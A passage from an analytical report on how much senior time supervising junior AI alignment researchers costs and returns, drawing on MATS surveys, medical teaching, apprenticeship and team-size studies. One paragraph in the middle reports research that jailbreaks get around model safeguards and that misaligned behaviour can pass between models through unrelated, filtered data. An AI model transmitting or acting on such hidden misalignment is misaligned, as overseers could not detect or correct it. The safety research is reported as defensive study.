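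With a student present, the doctors saw 3.3 patients an hour instead of 3.9, but they worked 52 minutes longer, so the number of patients they saw in a day hardly changed. Their workday was 27 minutes longer, and they had 25 minutes less personal time, mostly because they spent lunch with the student. Counting only patients per day would miss this extra work. Alignment mentors may also do some of their supervision in the evenings, in which case they lose fewer hours of research than they spend supervising. The 95% who expected their own projects to suffer presumably couldn't fit all of their supervision into their personal time.

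Vinson and colleagues also followed 12 doctors at teaching clinics. Having a student made no significant difference to how many hours these doctors worked or how many patients they saw, but they saw only 2.3 patients an hour even without a student. Vinson and colleagues suspect that the clinics had already slowed their schedules to leave room for teaching. Similarly, a research team lead who hasn't worked without juniors for years has no recent period to compare with, so supervision can seem to take no time.

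Other estimates of how much students slow doctors down vary widely. *A time and motion study of the effect of ambulatory medical students* (Denton, Durning and colleagues, 2005) compared 33 clinic sessions with a student and 50 without, run by the same seven doctors, and found that a student added 32.3 minutes to a session. *Precepting Medical Students* (Huffman, 1998) reports earlier estimates that range from 0.65 fewer patients a day to 0.6 fewer an hour, or almost five fewer over an eight-hour day. In *Making clinical teaching visible*, a small study of hospital rounds, about a quarter of the time went to students, but the share varied widely between doctors.

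Only part of the time a supervisor spends with a student is lost to other work. According to *Costs of preceptors' time spent teaching*, doctors spent 3.79 hours a day on activities involving a student, but only about 1.23 of those hours were extra, because they would have seen most of the same patients anyway. The 1.23 figure is rough because it assumes that only 20% of the time spent seeing patients with the student was extra.

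An alignment mentor whose fellow works on the mentor's own question may spend much of the weekly meeting on problems they would have had to think about anyway, so two hours of contact might take well under two hours from the mentor's research. If the fellow chose their own topic, nearly all of the meeting time probably comes out of the mentor's research.

The clinical evidence is mixed on whether a more independent junior takes less of the senior's time. Vinson and colleagues found that doctors who became less productive with a student were more likely to have let the student see patients alone. They suggest that the doctor then had to listen to the student's account and examine the patient again. They call the finding tentative because they looked for the pattern only after collecting the data. But *What do general practitioners do differently when consulting with a medical student?* (Walters,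 Prideaux and colleagues, 2009) reports that consultations take the doctor no longer when a student sees the patient first in a separate room.

Perhaps the most important factor is how much of the junior's work the senior has to repeat. A senior who doesn't trust a junior's result may have to go through the code before building on it. The junior's independence saves senior time only once their results are reliable enough for the senior to skip that step.

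More advanced trainees seem to reduce a senior's output less, and can even raise it. *Impact of Medical Trainees on Efficiency and Productivity in the Emergency Department* (Valentine, Poulson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 13 US studies. Medical students made no difference to how much work the supervising doctors got through, while residents, who have finished medical school and are training in a specialty, increased it moderately. Patients generally waited somewhat longer with either kind of trainee, by a median of 26 minutes for residents. The evidence is weak, since only two of the studies had a low risk of bias and residents may pick more complicated patients. Still, it seems plausible that a fellow with a PhD could add to a mentor's output in the same weeks that an undergraduate would reduce it.

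How much supervision takes from a senior researcher may also depend on how good the researcher is. *Productivity, efficiency, and overall performance comparisons* found that, in a single emergency department, doctors who performed best alone did worse overall when working with residents, while those who performed poorly alone did better. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, since a doctor whose solo figures benefited from luck will tend to look worse in any other comparison. If part of the effect is real, supervision takes the most from the best researchers, who are also the mentors juniors most want.

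None of these measures captures much about quality. The private doctors spent 27 fewer minutes a day on patient care when they had a student, and Vinson and colleagues don't know whether the patients were worse off. Similarly, a senior researcher who supervises might still publish on schedule but think less carefully about each paper, which would be very hard to detect from outside.

### Interrupted concentration

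Thirty questions of two minutes each probably take more of a senior researcher's time than a single hour of supervision, though a survey would count both as one hour. A senior who stops halfway through a proof or a difficult bug has to work their way back into it. Doctors already switch tasks every few minutes, so the clinic studies may understate this lost time for researchers, who often need several uninterrupted hours.

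The direct evidence is a few remarks. One MATS mentor was less productive at the programme's Berkeley venue than at other offices, and thought this was mainly because they worked in a public area and were interrupted more often. *Virtual Supervision in a Family Medicine Residency Program* is an account by doctors who took calls from residents between their own remote appointments early in the pandemic. They felt this fragmented both the care and the teaching, and concluded they had to see fewer patients on supervision days. They didn't try to measure the loss.

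Mentors can limit interruptions by answering questions in batches, as the New York University group's 48-hour limit allows, but a fellow may then be stuck for two days. Mentors valued an hour of their time at $690, and the same survey puts an hour of a fellow's time at about $160, so a mentor's hour is worth just over four of a fellow's. If a question takes 15 minutes of the mentor's time, including the time needed to get back to work, it is worth asking straight away when it saves the fellow more than about 65 minutes. By this rough estimate, a fellow who expects to lose an afternoon should interrupt, and one who expects to solve the problem within half an hour should keep trying.

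## What supervised juniors return, and cases where it was less than the cost

In return for 35 to 45 hours of a mentor's research time, some fellows finish a project the mentor cares about. Others become colleagues, or give the mentor practice that makes the next fellow easier to supervise. These returns are harder to measure than the hours, partly because much of the benefit goes to people other than the mentor, often a year or more after the project ends.

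### What mentors said they gained

Rocket and colleagues asked the winter 2023-24 mentors what they had hoped to get from mentoring and what they got. The most common benefits were helping new researchers, gaining experience as a mentor, advancing AI safety in general and advancing their own projects. Slightly more mentors said they had helped new researchers and gained experience than had hoped to. Far fewer said they had advanced their own research agenda than had hoped to do so.

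Rocket and colleagues think first-time mentors had hoped for more than anyone could do in ten weeks. That seems plausible, since most of the mentors were new to MATS. Still, SERI had hoped early on that fellows would soon be useful as research assistants, and for a good number of mentors that winter they apparently weren't.

MATS also asked mentors for the biggest thing that had happened only because they mentored. One mentor named "the whole line of steering vectors", which they thought had had a huge impact, and some work on interpreting a maze-solving network. A steering vector is a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Another mentor expected the projects to lead to at least one high-impact paper at a top conference. A third had gained more in mentoring skill than in research output, which they attributed partly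 to unusual circumstances. They estimated that the programme had brought forward their development as a mentor by three to six months.

The maze work came from a cohort two rounds before the one the survey covered. Vanessa Kosoy, who also mentored that winter, said she had got a researcher from an earlier cohort hired to work on her agenda. Perhaps the most valuable returns take at least half a year to appear, or perhaps mentors who have taken part several times have had more chances to see a success. Either way, a survey at the end of ten weeks will miss some of the best results.

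Adrià Garriga-Alonso, another mentor, made progress on ideas he considered important but hadn't had time for. This comes close to meeting the break-even condition's definition of usable output, because nobody else was about to do the work. But researchers usually start with the ideas they think are best. If so, fellows often work on ideas that mentors ranked below their own current projects, and a month of progress on those ideas is worth less than a month of the mentor's usual research.

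Mentors' willingness to take on fellows is probably better evidence than testimonials, which a programme can select. For winter 2024-25, 87 prospective mentors applied to MATS and asked for 223 fellows in total, when MATS expected to accept about 80. People with their own research to do would be unlikely to ask for so many fellows if they expected to regret it. But MATS raises the money for fellows' housing and offices, so a mentor's request shows only that the mentor thinks a fellow is worth the hours, not that the fellow is worth the hours and the money together. Some mentors also want to help newcomers, and would supervise them even if their own research suffered.

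### Papers from recent cohorts

MATS (2026) reports that by June 2026 its participants had coauthored more than 200 papers, with over 12,300 citations. A slightly older MATS count was 160 papers and 7,800 citations. These totals show that fellows produce research, but it's hard to conclude much else from them. Old papers keep gaining citations, so the citation total would rise for a while even if recent fellows wrote nothing. The paper count includes any paper a participant coauthored, regardless of who had the idea or did most of the work.

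Counts for each cohort are more useful. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, an analysis from spring 2026, lists how many alumni have published at least once. MATS numbers its main programme and its extension separately, so we can compare fellows who left after the main programme with those who stayed on:

| Cohort | Left after the main programme | Continued into the extension |
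|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023-24 | 14 of 26 published (54%) | 19 of 25 published (76%) |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Winter 2024-25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |

Over the four cohorts, about 60% of the fellows who left have published, compared with 75% of those who continued. The extension may not account for all of this difference, because fellows normally need their mentor's endorsement to continue, and those who did were probably more likely to publish anyway. The summer 2025 rates will rise, because those fellows have had less time to publish. In the following winter's cohort, 12 of 87 fellows had published after about six months.

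These counts also allow a rough check on mentors' optimism. Halfway through the winter 2023-24 programme, mentors thought that 43 of the 56 fellows they rated (77%) could get a first-author paper into a top conference within a year if they wanted to. More than two years later, 33 of the 51 fellows listed for that winter (65%) had published anything. The two groups don't match exactly, and some fellows may have taken jobs in which they don't publish. Even so, the mentors' ratings look too optimistic to use as a measure of what fellows returned.

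Ratings may still be some use for comparing fellows with each other. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that mentors gave about 25% to 35% of fellows an overall score of 8 or more out of 10, a share that hardly changed over four cohorts. In a companion analysis, MATS (2026) found that applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in these scores, depending on the cohort. A mentor who takes on a fellow is therefore taking some risk, and the projects that go well have to make up for those that don't.

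Anthropic runs a programme in which the project is more likely to matter to the mentor, because its researchers propose questions that fit the company's priorities. Fellows choose one and work on it for four months. Anthropic counts more than 200 fellows since early 2025 and reports that over 65% have published work from their fellowship. The share seems to have fallen, since an earlier announcement said that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. When Anthropic launched the programme, it wanted every fellow to write a paper as first or joint first author. The apparent fall may not mean that fellows are producing less, because the newest ones have had little time to publish and "published work" isn't the same measure as "produced papers". Anthropic also planned to give the first fellows six months rather than four.

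Some of these projects were clearly useful. One fellow developed a method that needs only a handful of examples to block whole classes of jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic describes this as a key component of the protections for models it deploys at ASL-3, one of its risk levels. Other fellows discovered that a model can pass on a trait through unrelated data. If a model with a preference for owls generates sequences of numbers, a second model trained on those numbers develops the same preference, provided both started from the same base model. Misaligned behaviour spreads the same way, even after careful filtering of the data.

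Anthropic's researchers proposed the questions, so some of this research would presumably have happened without fellows, though later or in place of other work. The fellows therefore added less than the full value of the results. The cost is also higher than at MATS. Anthropic provides about $15,000 of computing a month, or $60,000 over four months. That alone exceeds Kidd's estimate of the total cost of an additional MATS fellow, and it equals about 87 hours of a senior's time at $690 an hour.

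Anthropic can get more in return for its supervision time, though. Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to work there full time, so the company keeps much of the benefit that Becker expected a firm to lose when its trainees leave. It also learns how each fellow works before making an offer. A mentor at a university or small nonprofit with no job to offer may spend the same four months supervising someone who becomes an excellent employee elsewhere.

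Smaller programmes publish less about their results. SPAR, a part-time research programme, says in *Research program for AI risks* that most of its projects lead to papers, but it gives no numbers.

### What fellows would have done anyway

None of these counts has a comparison group. People who get into MATS or the Anthropic programme are unusually able and keen to do research, and many would have published something without either programme. The lack of a comparison matters more when the return is close to the cost.

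Suppose that supervising a fellow through the main programme and the extension takes the equivalent of 200 senior hours, with spending converted to hours, and that a senior would need 500 hours to write an equally good paper without help. Both figures are invented. Ignoring the value of training, supervision breaks even if fellows add 0.4 of a paper each on average. If 75% of fellows publish one paper and none of them would have done so otherwise, supervision returns almost twice what it takes. If 75% still publish but half of those would have written something just as good anyway, fellows add only 0.375 of a paper each on average, and supervision returns slightly less than it takes.

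MATS has asked alumni what would have happened without the programme. In an earlier survey, one respondent wrote that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, would not exist without it. A founder of Timaeus thought that something like its agenda would have appeared anyway, but that MATS had probably brought it forward by more than a year. Another answer was that Cadenza Labs probably would not have happened in any form without MATS. Alumni know their own histories well, but they can't observe what they would have done otherwise, and MATS published only a selection of their answers.

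If these founders are roughly right, a few organisations may account for most of what the programme has returned. At 94 senior hours per fellow, the lower total in the ten-week example, 500 fellows took about 47,000 hours, or roughly 24 years of one senior's work. MATS credits its alumni with founding more than 30 organisations and research teams. If each added a little over nine months of senior-quality work that the field wouldn't otherwise have had, together they would make up for all the senior time, even if no fellow ever wrote a useful paper. That is a small amount of work for an organisation that lasts several years. But many of the people these organisations hired could have done safety research elsewhere, so the field might have had some of that work anyway. The calculation also leaves out senior time spent on extensions.

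A more recent survey shows how hard it is to separate gains to the fellow from gains to the field. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 MATS alumni answered a question about how the programme had helped them. Thirty-two said it had improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it had strengthened their résumé, 24 had made professional connections and 21 had got a reference from their mentor. (The written summary says that alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials, which is true only if the last two are added together.) Better skills add to what the field can do, but a stronger résumé may only decide which of two equally good applicants gets a job, which doesn't help the field. Résumés and references do help the field when they stop an employer from hiring the wrong person, and Teichman's interviewees thought this was a real benefit.

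MATS could get a better estimate from people it nearly admitted. For summer 2026, it made about 120 offers and put about 63 more applicants on a waiting list. Some people on such a list normally get places when others drop out. MATS could follow everyone on the list for two years and compare what those who got in achieved with what the rest did. The comparison would be imperfect, because places probably go to applicants whom mentors ranked higher. The sample would also be small. If half of the 63 got in, and 75% of them published compared with 50% of the rest, the difference would only just be distinguishable from chance. Combining three or four cohorts would help a good deal, and MATS already collects most of the data.

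### Returns that arrive late

The fellows who continued after the ten-week winter 2023-24 programme felt that by its end they had only just started to build momentum and were far from publishable results. MATS reports that about 75% of them published during or after the four-month extension, although a blog post or a codebase was enough to count. It gives the share of the whole group with a peer-reviewed paper as 57% in one passage and implies about 43% in another. The figures come from surveys that at most 18 of the 36 fellows answered, so the difference amounts to two or three people. Fellows were evenly divided between falling short of their own goals, meeting them and exceeding them.

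The length of a project strongly affects whether supervision repays the senior's time. Suppose a fellow uses three senior hours a week for the ten weeks of the main programme and produces nothing usable. During a six-month extension, the fellow needs one hour a week and does work that would have taken the senior four. The senior is 30 hours down at the end of the main programme, recovers three hours each week after that, breaks even in week 20, and is 48 hours ahead by the end of the extension. These numbers are invented and leave out the stipend, but most projects probably follow roughly this pattern. The fellow has to learn the tools, choose a question and make the usual early mistakes before producing anything useful, so a programme that stops in week ten spends senior time on all of this and then gives up most of the return.

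Firms that train apprentices face the same problem, and it has been measured much better there. National surveys in Germany and Switzerland compare what a firm spends on an apprentice, mainly wages and the trainers' time, with the value of the apprentice's productive work. German firms on average lose money during the training. In the 2017/18 survey by Germany's Federal Institute for Vocational Education and Training, an apprentice cost a firm €20,855 a year and did work worth €14,377, so the firm recovered about 69% of its costs and lost €6,478. Swiss firms on average make a net gain before the apprenticeship ends.

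Swiss apprentices earn less relative to skilled workers than German apprentices do, so the firm needs less work from them to cover their pay. They also spend more of their time on productive tasks, whereas German firms have tended to give apprentices more practice exercises whose results nobody uses. The length of the apprenticeship matters too, because in the final year an apprentice can do much of a skilled worker's job for an apprentice's wage. German firms still have a reason to train at a loss, since they keep many of their apprentices and avoid the cost of recruiting skilled workers.

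For alignment mentors, the wage is the least relevant of these because the mentor usually doesn't pay it, and the use of time is more relevant. A fellow who spends five of the ten weeks on tutorials and choosing a question is like an apprentice doing practice exercises, and the work done in the other five weeks has to make up for all of the mentor's time. The fellow may be learning a lot, but the mentor gets little back unless the fellow stays.

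The comparison with apprenticeships is limited in two ways. A firm can price an apprentice's work at what it would otherwise pay somebody to do it, but nobody knows the price of a half-finished experiment. The surveys also value a trainer's hour at what the firm pays for it. If a senior researcher's hour is worth much more than they are paid for it, as many people in the field believe, the same method would understate the cost of supervision.

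Employers also need time to judge a junior. Several organisations told Teichman that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. MATS reports that some organisations nevertheless wanted trials of only four weeks, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. These views conflict only if a programme has a single purpose. Four weeks may be enough to see whether somebody fits a particular team, but it is almost certainly too short for the research to be worth the mentor's time. A programme that adopted the shorter trial would have to justify that time by better hiring alone.

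### Supervision that did not pay

First-hand accounts of supervision that wasn't worth it are rare in alignment. Redwood Research has given perhaps the most candid account of a training effort that partly disappointed its organisers, though it doesn't quite show that supervising the juniors wasn't worth it.

In December 2021, Redwood brought about 40 people to Berkeley for MLAB, a three-week intensive machine learning bootcamp. Buck Shlegeris, talking with Ryan Greenblatt in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, thinks it went pretty well and that many of the participants, maybe the majority, now work on AI safety, although he accepts that Redwood made no difference to a lot of them. One of the larger returns was Greenblatt himself, who had agreed to write teaching material and help with the classes, and then stayed to do research at Redwood.

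About a year later, Redwood ran a second programme, REMIX, in which a large group of juniors did interpretability research. Redwood hoped to get useful findings, people to hire and practice at running large collaborative projects. It also wrote that its recent progress made it much more plausible that researchers could reliably explain how a model produces a behaviour. But by the time the programme ran, Redwood's researchers had lost much of their confidence in the approach. They had developed a way to score explanations, and the ones published over the years scored unimpressively. Shlegeris remembers walking around an empty classroom during a week's break in the bootcamp, wondering whether this kind of research made sense.

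He now thinks Redwood should not have done interpretability at all, and Greenblatt calls that view pretty reasonable. Greenblatt attributes many of the mistakes to Redwood's researchers not being very good at research yet, especially at judging which projects tend to work and when to give up. Neither of them blames the juniors or claims that REMIX took more senior time than it was worth, and some participants may have used what they learned elsewhere. But if the seniors abandon a research direction soon after a programme, nobody at the organisation is likely to build on the juniors' results, however careful the work was, so much of the return has to come from training and hiring.

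A senior who chooses a poor direction and works alone loses their own months, but if ten juniors follow the same direction, the field loses their months as well. This differs from the loss people usually have in mind, where a weak junior wastes a strong senior's time. The juniors who most need guidance are also the least able to notice that the direction is poor. The break-even condition covers the case of a poor direction, because the juniors' usable output turns out to be small, but a programme that only screens its applicants won't prevent it.

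Redwood's experience also gives some idea of how often a senior's own research fails. Greenblatt spent a long time studying how small language models choose between "is" and "was" when predicting the next word. He found a great many overlapping rules of thumb and no clear way to write them down, and most of his interpretability work was never published. If a mentor spends two months supervising a project that fails, the fair comparison is with what they would have produced on average in that time, including failed projects, rather than with a paper they could have written.

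The losses at MATS are less dramatic. In summer 2023, more fellows saw their publication record as an obstacle to their career at the end of the programme than at the start. Rocket and colleagues suspect that fellows that summer had changed direction repeatedly or worked on things they couldn't publish. The number fell the following winter. A fellow who changes direction three times in eight weeks has probably used a good deal of a mentor's time on questions that neither will return to. Changing direction might still be the right decision if the earlier questions were hopeless. The mentor's time is more likely to be wasted when the topics are far from their own research, because they then have no use for what they learned.

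Other work by juniors creates more work for the senior. The clearest example is the badly designed AI-written code that Teichman's interviewees complained about. If a junior's code takes a senior 10 hours to review and another 30 to replace, the senior has spent 40 hours on something they could have written in 30, not counting meetings. Estimates of supervision time rarely include these hours, because by then the senior thinks of the work as their own. AI tools have presumably made the problem more common, since a junior can now produce far more code in a week than a senior can check.

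Some programmes reduce what is lost when a project fails instead of trying to prevent failure. AI Safety Camp, which is part-time and online, lets less established researchers propose and lead projects so that it doesn't compete for the best-known mentors. The projects may be weaker on average, but a failed project takes less time away from research that the field would miss.

Failed supervision is probably more common than published accounts suggest. A mentor usually has only a few fellows at a time, and programmes often publish their names, so even an anonymous complaint could identify the fellow and damage their career. Mentors have little to gain from writing about a failed project, and a programme that depends on donations has little reason to ask them to. The loss is also hard to see because it is mostly research the mentor would otherwise have done. A mentor who regretted supervising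 would probably just decline the next invitation.

Surveys of fellows have a similar bias, since people who are doing well are more likely to reply. MATS warns that its 2025 alumni survey overrepresents successful alumni. Its follow-up on the 2024 extension does report some poor outcomes, perhaps because staff also interviewed people. Three of the 18 fellows who responded had no job or funding about five months after the extension, and no fellow who had planned to join a leading AI company had clearly done so.

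Programmes could learn more by asking each mentor privately, a year after the project, whether they would supervise the same fellow again knowing how it turned out. By then the mentor would know whether the results had held up and been used, and the fellow would no longer need the mentor's endorsement for an extension. The programme could publish the share of mentors who said no without identifying anyone.

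## How many juniors one senior can supervise

A mentor can supervise only a limited number of fellows, even if they expect every one to be worth supervising. Management researchers call the number of juniors one senior supervises at the same time the senior's "span". Small differences in span add up across a field. 300 seniors provide 600 places if they each take two juniors and 1,800 if they each take six.

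### A formula based on questions

The best-known theory of span comes from Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*. Garicano describes an organisation in which ordinary workers deal with the common problems and pass the harder ones to specialists, whose time is limited. Suppose each junior meets one problem per period and can't solve a share *q* of them, and each question takes a fraction *h* of the senior's time in that period. One junior then uses *hq* of the senior's time, so the largest number of juniors the senior can support is

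span = 1 / (*h* × *q*)

Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, in *Inequality and the Organization of Knowledge*, derive the same formula in different notation.

For example, a junior might meet one problem each working day and need help with half of them, with each question taking an hour of the senior's eight-hour day. Then *h* is 1/8, *q* is 1/2 and the span is 16. These numbers are invented, but they imply 2.5 hours of help a week per junior, which is between the median and the mean that fellows reported in winter 2023-24. A senior with 16 juniors would spend the whole day answering questions. A mentor who sets aside eight hours a week, a fifth of that time, could supervise 3.2 juniors.

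| Problems the junior can't solve | Span of a full-time supervisor | Span at 8 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | 3.2 |
| 40% | 20 | 4 |
| 25% | 32 | 6.4 |
| 10% | 80 | 16 |

Halving either *q* or the time each question takes doubles the number of juniors one senior can supervise. The same percentage-point drop in *q* matters more when juniors are already good. With a full-time supervisor, reducing *q* from 50% to 40% makes room for four more juniors, while reducing it from 20% to 10% makes room for 40 more.

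An organisation can also put intermediate supervisors between the senior and the juniors. In the example, if they can answer four fifths of the questions they get, only 10% of problems reach the senior, who could then support 80 juniors through five intermediate supervisors. One MATS mentor who models pandemics does something like this on a small scale. He meets his fellow for 30 to 60 minutes a week, and a postdoc or PhD student from his group gives further feedback about as often. The extra layer saves the senior's time but requires people who can answer most research questions themselves, and alignment may be short of them too.

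In the theory, the most knowledgeable seniors end up with the most knowledgeable juniors. A senior's knowledge is worth more when a large team can use it, and a large team is possible only if its members ask few questions. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) cites evidence of this pattern in US law firms. The pattern is a reason not to copy the number of juniors a well-known mentor supervises. Neel Nanda's ten fellows in winter 2023-24 had all come through his month of training, so we can't infer from their number how many fellows a new mentor could take, or how many Nanda could have taken without such careful selection.

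### What the formula leaves out

A span of 80 isn't believable for research, however good the juniors are, probably mainly because the formula counts only the questions juniors ask. In the model, workers who meet a problem that is too hard know they don't have the solution, but junior researchers often don't realize this, for example when a bug produces a plausible graph.

Suppose the junior in the example notices only 60% of the problems they can't solve. They now ask about 30% of problems instead of 50%, and the formula gives a span of about 27 instead of 16. The junior seems to need less supervision because they are worse at judging their own work, and one problem in five goes wrong unnoticed. If the senior spends 15 minutes checking every result that arrives without a question, and an hour on each failure the checks reveal, the true span is about 12.

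Even when juniors are better, the time needed to check their work also limits how many one senior can supervise. If each junior produces one result a day and each result takes 15 minutes to check, a full-time supervisor can check the work of at most 32 juniors, even if all of it is correct. If AI tools let each junior produce three results a day, the limit falls to about 11. Beyond that limit, the senior can take more juniors only by checking less, which is safe only if the juniors reliably catch their own mistakes.

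Garicano also assumes that the same problem never comes up twice, so answering a question teaches the worker nothing. Fellows do learn from the answers, so a mentor could probably supervise more fellows who are six months in than new arrivals.

Finally, the problems in Garicano's model differ only in difficulty. But five fellows working on one codebase are easier to follow than five working on unrelated questions, even if all the questions are equally hard. *Organization Design for Complex Worlds* (Libgober 2026) models this kind of variation. Headquarters groups workers into teams so that it has less to keep track of, but members of a large team find it harder to adapt to their own circumstances. If headquarters can pay attention to more, it chooses smaller teams. Similarly, a mentor with more time might let fellows work on separate projects instead of taking more fellows. The number of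 fellows per mentor could then stay the same or fall while supervision improved.

### When each junior takes more time than the last

In the formula, every junior takes the same amount of the senior's time, and the senior can be busy every minute. In practice, juniors' questions arrive unevenly, so waiting times become long even before the senior runs out of hours.

Suppose the mentor with eight hours a week for supervision has juniors who each ask two or three one-hour questions a week. In the simplest textbook queue model, a lone junior waits an average of a little over two working hours for the mentor to start on a question. The average wait rises to about a day with two juniors and nearly two weeks with three, although the formula allows for three. The model overstates the wait, because a junior who is stuck asks fewer new questions, but the third junior clearly adds a much longer delay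 than the second.

Software engineers know a similar effect as Brooks's law. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. One cause is that newcomers have to learn the project from the people who would otherwise be finishing it. The other is that larger teams need more communication. If everyone on a team of *n* has to coordinate with everyone else, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so growing from four people to eight raises the number of pairs from 6 to 28.

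Training time is a serious problem for short fellowships. A fellow who joins a ten-week project at the start of week six and needs three weeks to learn the code has two useful weeks left, and the work done in them has to make up for the time the others spent explaining. The number of pairs of people who need to talk matters less for many mentors, because eight fellows on eight separate projects need to talk to the mentor but not necessarily to each other. *A fourth explanation to Brooks' Law*, a 2019 paper, proposes the psychology of how groups develop as a further cause, but doesn't measure it.

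Most later studies examine team size, not the effect of people joining late. The most careful is probably *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022), which analysed 201 open-source projects with more than 100,000 developers in total. Most projects on GitHub, the site that hosts them, are tiny, so Gote and colleagues sampled from ten size bands. The largest project had 1,711 members. Among teams with similar patterns of collaboration, doubling the size reduced output per member by 22% to 30%, so total output still rose by 40% to 56%.

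Earlier studies had reached opposite conclusions about the direction of the effect. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) argued that output grows more than in proportion to team size. It also describes a rival study of 58 projects in which commits (saved sets of changes to the code) per developer fell, which works out at about 15% for each doubling of team size. According to *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024), one study that found a more-than-proportional gain also found that the gain weakened in teams of more than ten. Gote and colleagues think the conflict can be explained by differences in how researchers choose projects and measure output. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) repeated Gote and colleagues' central analysis with four different data-extraction tools and found a negative relationship with all four.

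The 22% to 30% figure is a weak guide to mentoring because Gote and colleagues count everyone who contributed code during a 42-week period as a member of the team. A large project attracts many people who contribute once and leave, which lowers the average even if nobody works more slowly. Two of their eight output measures suggested a best team size, 7 in one case and 19 in the other, but neither result held once they accounted for how team members worked together.

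Supervision time can also rise more slowly than headcount. One mentor in MATS's summer 2026 cohort, who works on the theory of when people can trust AI systems, offers each fellow a weekly hour alone and holds a two-hour weekly meeting for the whole group. One fellow would take three hours of his week, while four would take six, or an hour and a half each. For a mentor like this, a second fellow adds less work than the first, and the rising burden of supervision starts to matter only when the week fills up.

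### Spreading mentoring more thinly

Few mentors would leave a fellow waiting two weeks for an answer. They would more likely give each fellow a shorter answer, so an overloaded mentor may show up as worse supervision and not as longer hours. Chen and You (2026), in *Policy Learning with Network-Shaping Assignments*, include this in a model of how to assign juniors to mentors. A mentor with *n* juniors gives each of them mentoring of quality

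*Q* / (1 + χ(*n* − 1))

where *Q* is the quality a single junior would get and χ measures how quickly it falls as others join. If χ is 0, another junior takes nothing from the rest. If χ is 1, the mentor divides a fixed amount of mentoring equally between them.

The table shows an intermediate case, with *Q* set to 1 and χ to 0.2:

| Juniors | Quality for each | Total for the group | Added by the last junior |
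|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 2.14 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 2.50 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 2.78 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 3.33 | 0.15 |

Suppose each junior costs the equivalent of 0.3 in money and other resources. The mentor should then stop at four, because the fifth adds only 0.28. But a programme that looked only at averages wouldn't notice a problem until the group was much larger, because each of 12 juniors would still get mentoring worth slightly more than 0.3. If χ were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the best number would be eight. Nobody has estimated χ for research mentors. Chen and You chose the formula as a plausible assumption and didn't fit it to data on mentoring.

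Their model also allows juniors who share a mentor to help or hinder each other. The number of pairs grows as fast as in Brooks's law, but each pair may be a benefit, as it was for the winter 2023-24 fellow who got more help from another fellow than from a distant mentor. If fellows help each other enough, four working together may need less of the mentor's time than four working alone.

### Ratios in alignment programmes

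The number of fellows per mentor at MATS fell from about three in winter 2023-24 to 1.7 in summer 2025 and 1.2 in summer 2026. This doesn't show that a mentor can now supervise fewer than half as many people, because some fellows in 2026 had more than one mentor. Many mentors from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere shared a single pool of fellows that year. Each project in the pool had a primary mentor, who made the main decisions, and some also had co-mentors, who could be just as involved. If ten fellows had a project each, with five primary mentors leading two projects each and five co-mentors helping with two each, the programme would have one fellow per mentor, but every mentor would be supervising two fellows.

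The ratio also doesn't show how unevenly programmes distribute fellows among mentors. In winter 2023-24, Nanda had ten fellows, while the other mentors averaged 2.4 or 2.8, depending on which count of mentors is right. The ratio also leaves out everyone a mentor supervises outside the programme. For example, a team lead at an AI company with one fellow and six employees supervises seven people.

These ratios also didn't show how many fellows mentors could handle. Rocket and colleagues explain that in winter 2023-24 each mentor could set a maximum, but money ran out before most of them reached it. The requests for winter 2024-25 are more informative, averaging 2.6 fellows per prospective mentor. That is how many they thought they could manage, mostly alongside other research, though some of them had never tried.

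A MATS author who had interviewed safety teams gave a much higher number in a 2024 forum discussion, writing that each manager lets an organisation hire five to ten more people to run experiments. The author credited managers with about half of their team's output, which would make a manager worth 2.5 to 5 employees if the organisation could hire those people and couldn't have done so without the manager. This was one person's opinion, from before AI agents did much of the coding. It also concerned full-time managers of paid staff, and someone else might still be choosing the research direction.

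### Evidence from university research groups

Universities have far more data on group size than alignment programmes do. In *Research groups*, Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015) studied 398 heads of life-science groups in the United Kingdom. Larger groups published more papers, but doubling the size of a group less than doubled the number of papers. Citations and the standing of the journals rose only very slightly with group size.

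Cook and colleagues concluded that funders would get more research by paying for more small groups, unless a postdoc or PhD student costs less than 20% as much as a group leader. This suggests that adding a member to a group produces roughly a fifth as much research as adding a leader with a group. The conclusion assumes that more people capable of leading groups are available. If alignment already employs every capable senior it can find, another junior can only join an existing group or go without a place, and a fifth of a leader's output may well be worth having. The study also found that postdocs published more than PhD students, and in better journals, so headcount is a crude measure of a group's research capacity.

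*Rate of publication hastens, but number of publications slows academic promotion*, a 2022 study of professors, also found that publications rise with group size, and estimated that they peak somewhere above six members. But only 4% to 5% of assistant and associate professors, and 9% to 10% of full professors, worked in groups of six or more, so there is little data on where the peak is. Models that allowed for a peak typically explained less than 3% more of the variation.

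Paper counts don't show what happens to the juniors afterwards. The largest study of this, *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022), combined a crowdsourced database of academic family trees with publication records for 309,654 scientists in chemistry, physics and neuroscience. A mentee's group was everyone trained by the same mentor who graduated within five years before or after them. The largest quarter of groups in each year counted as big and the smallest quarter as small. A mentee "survived" if they trained at least one student of their own within 25 years.

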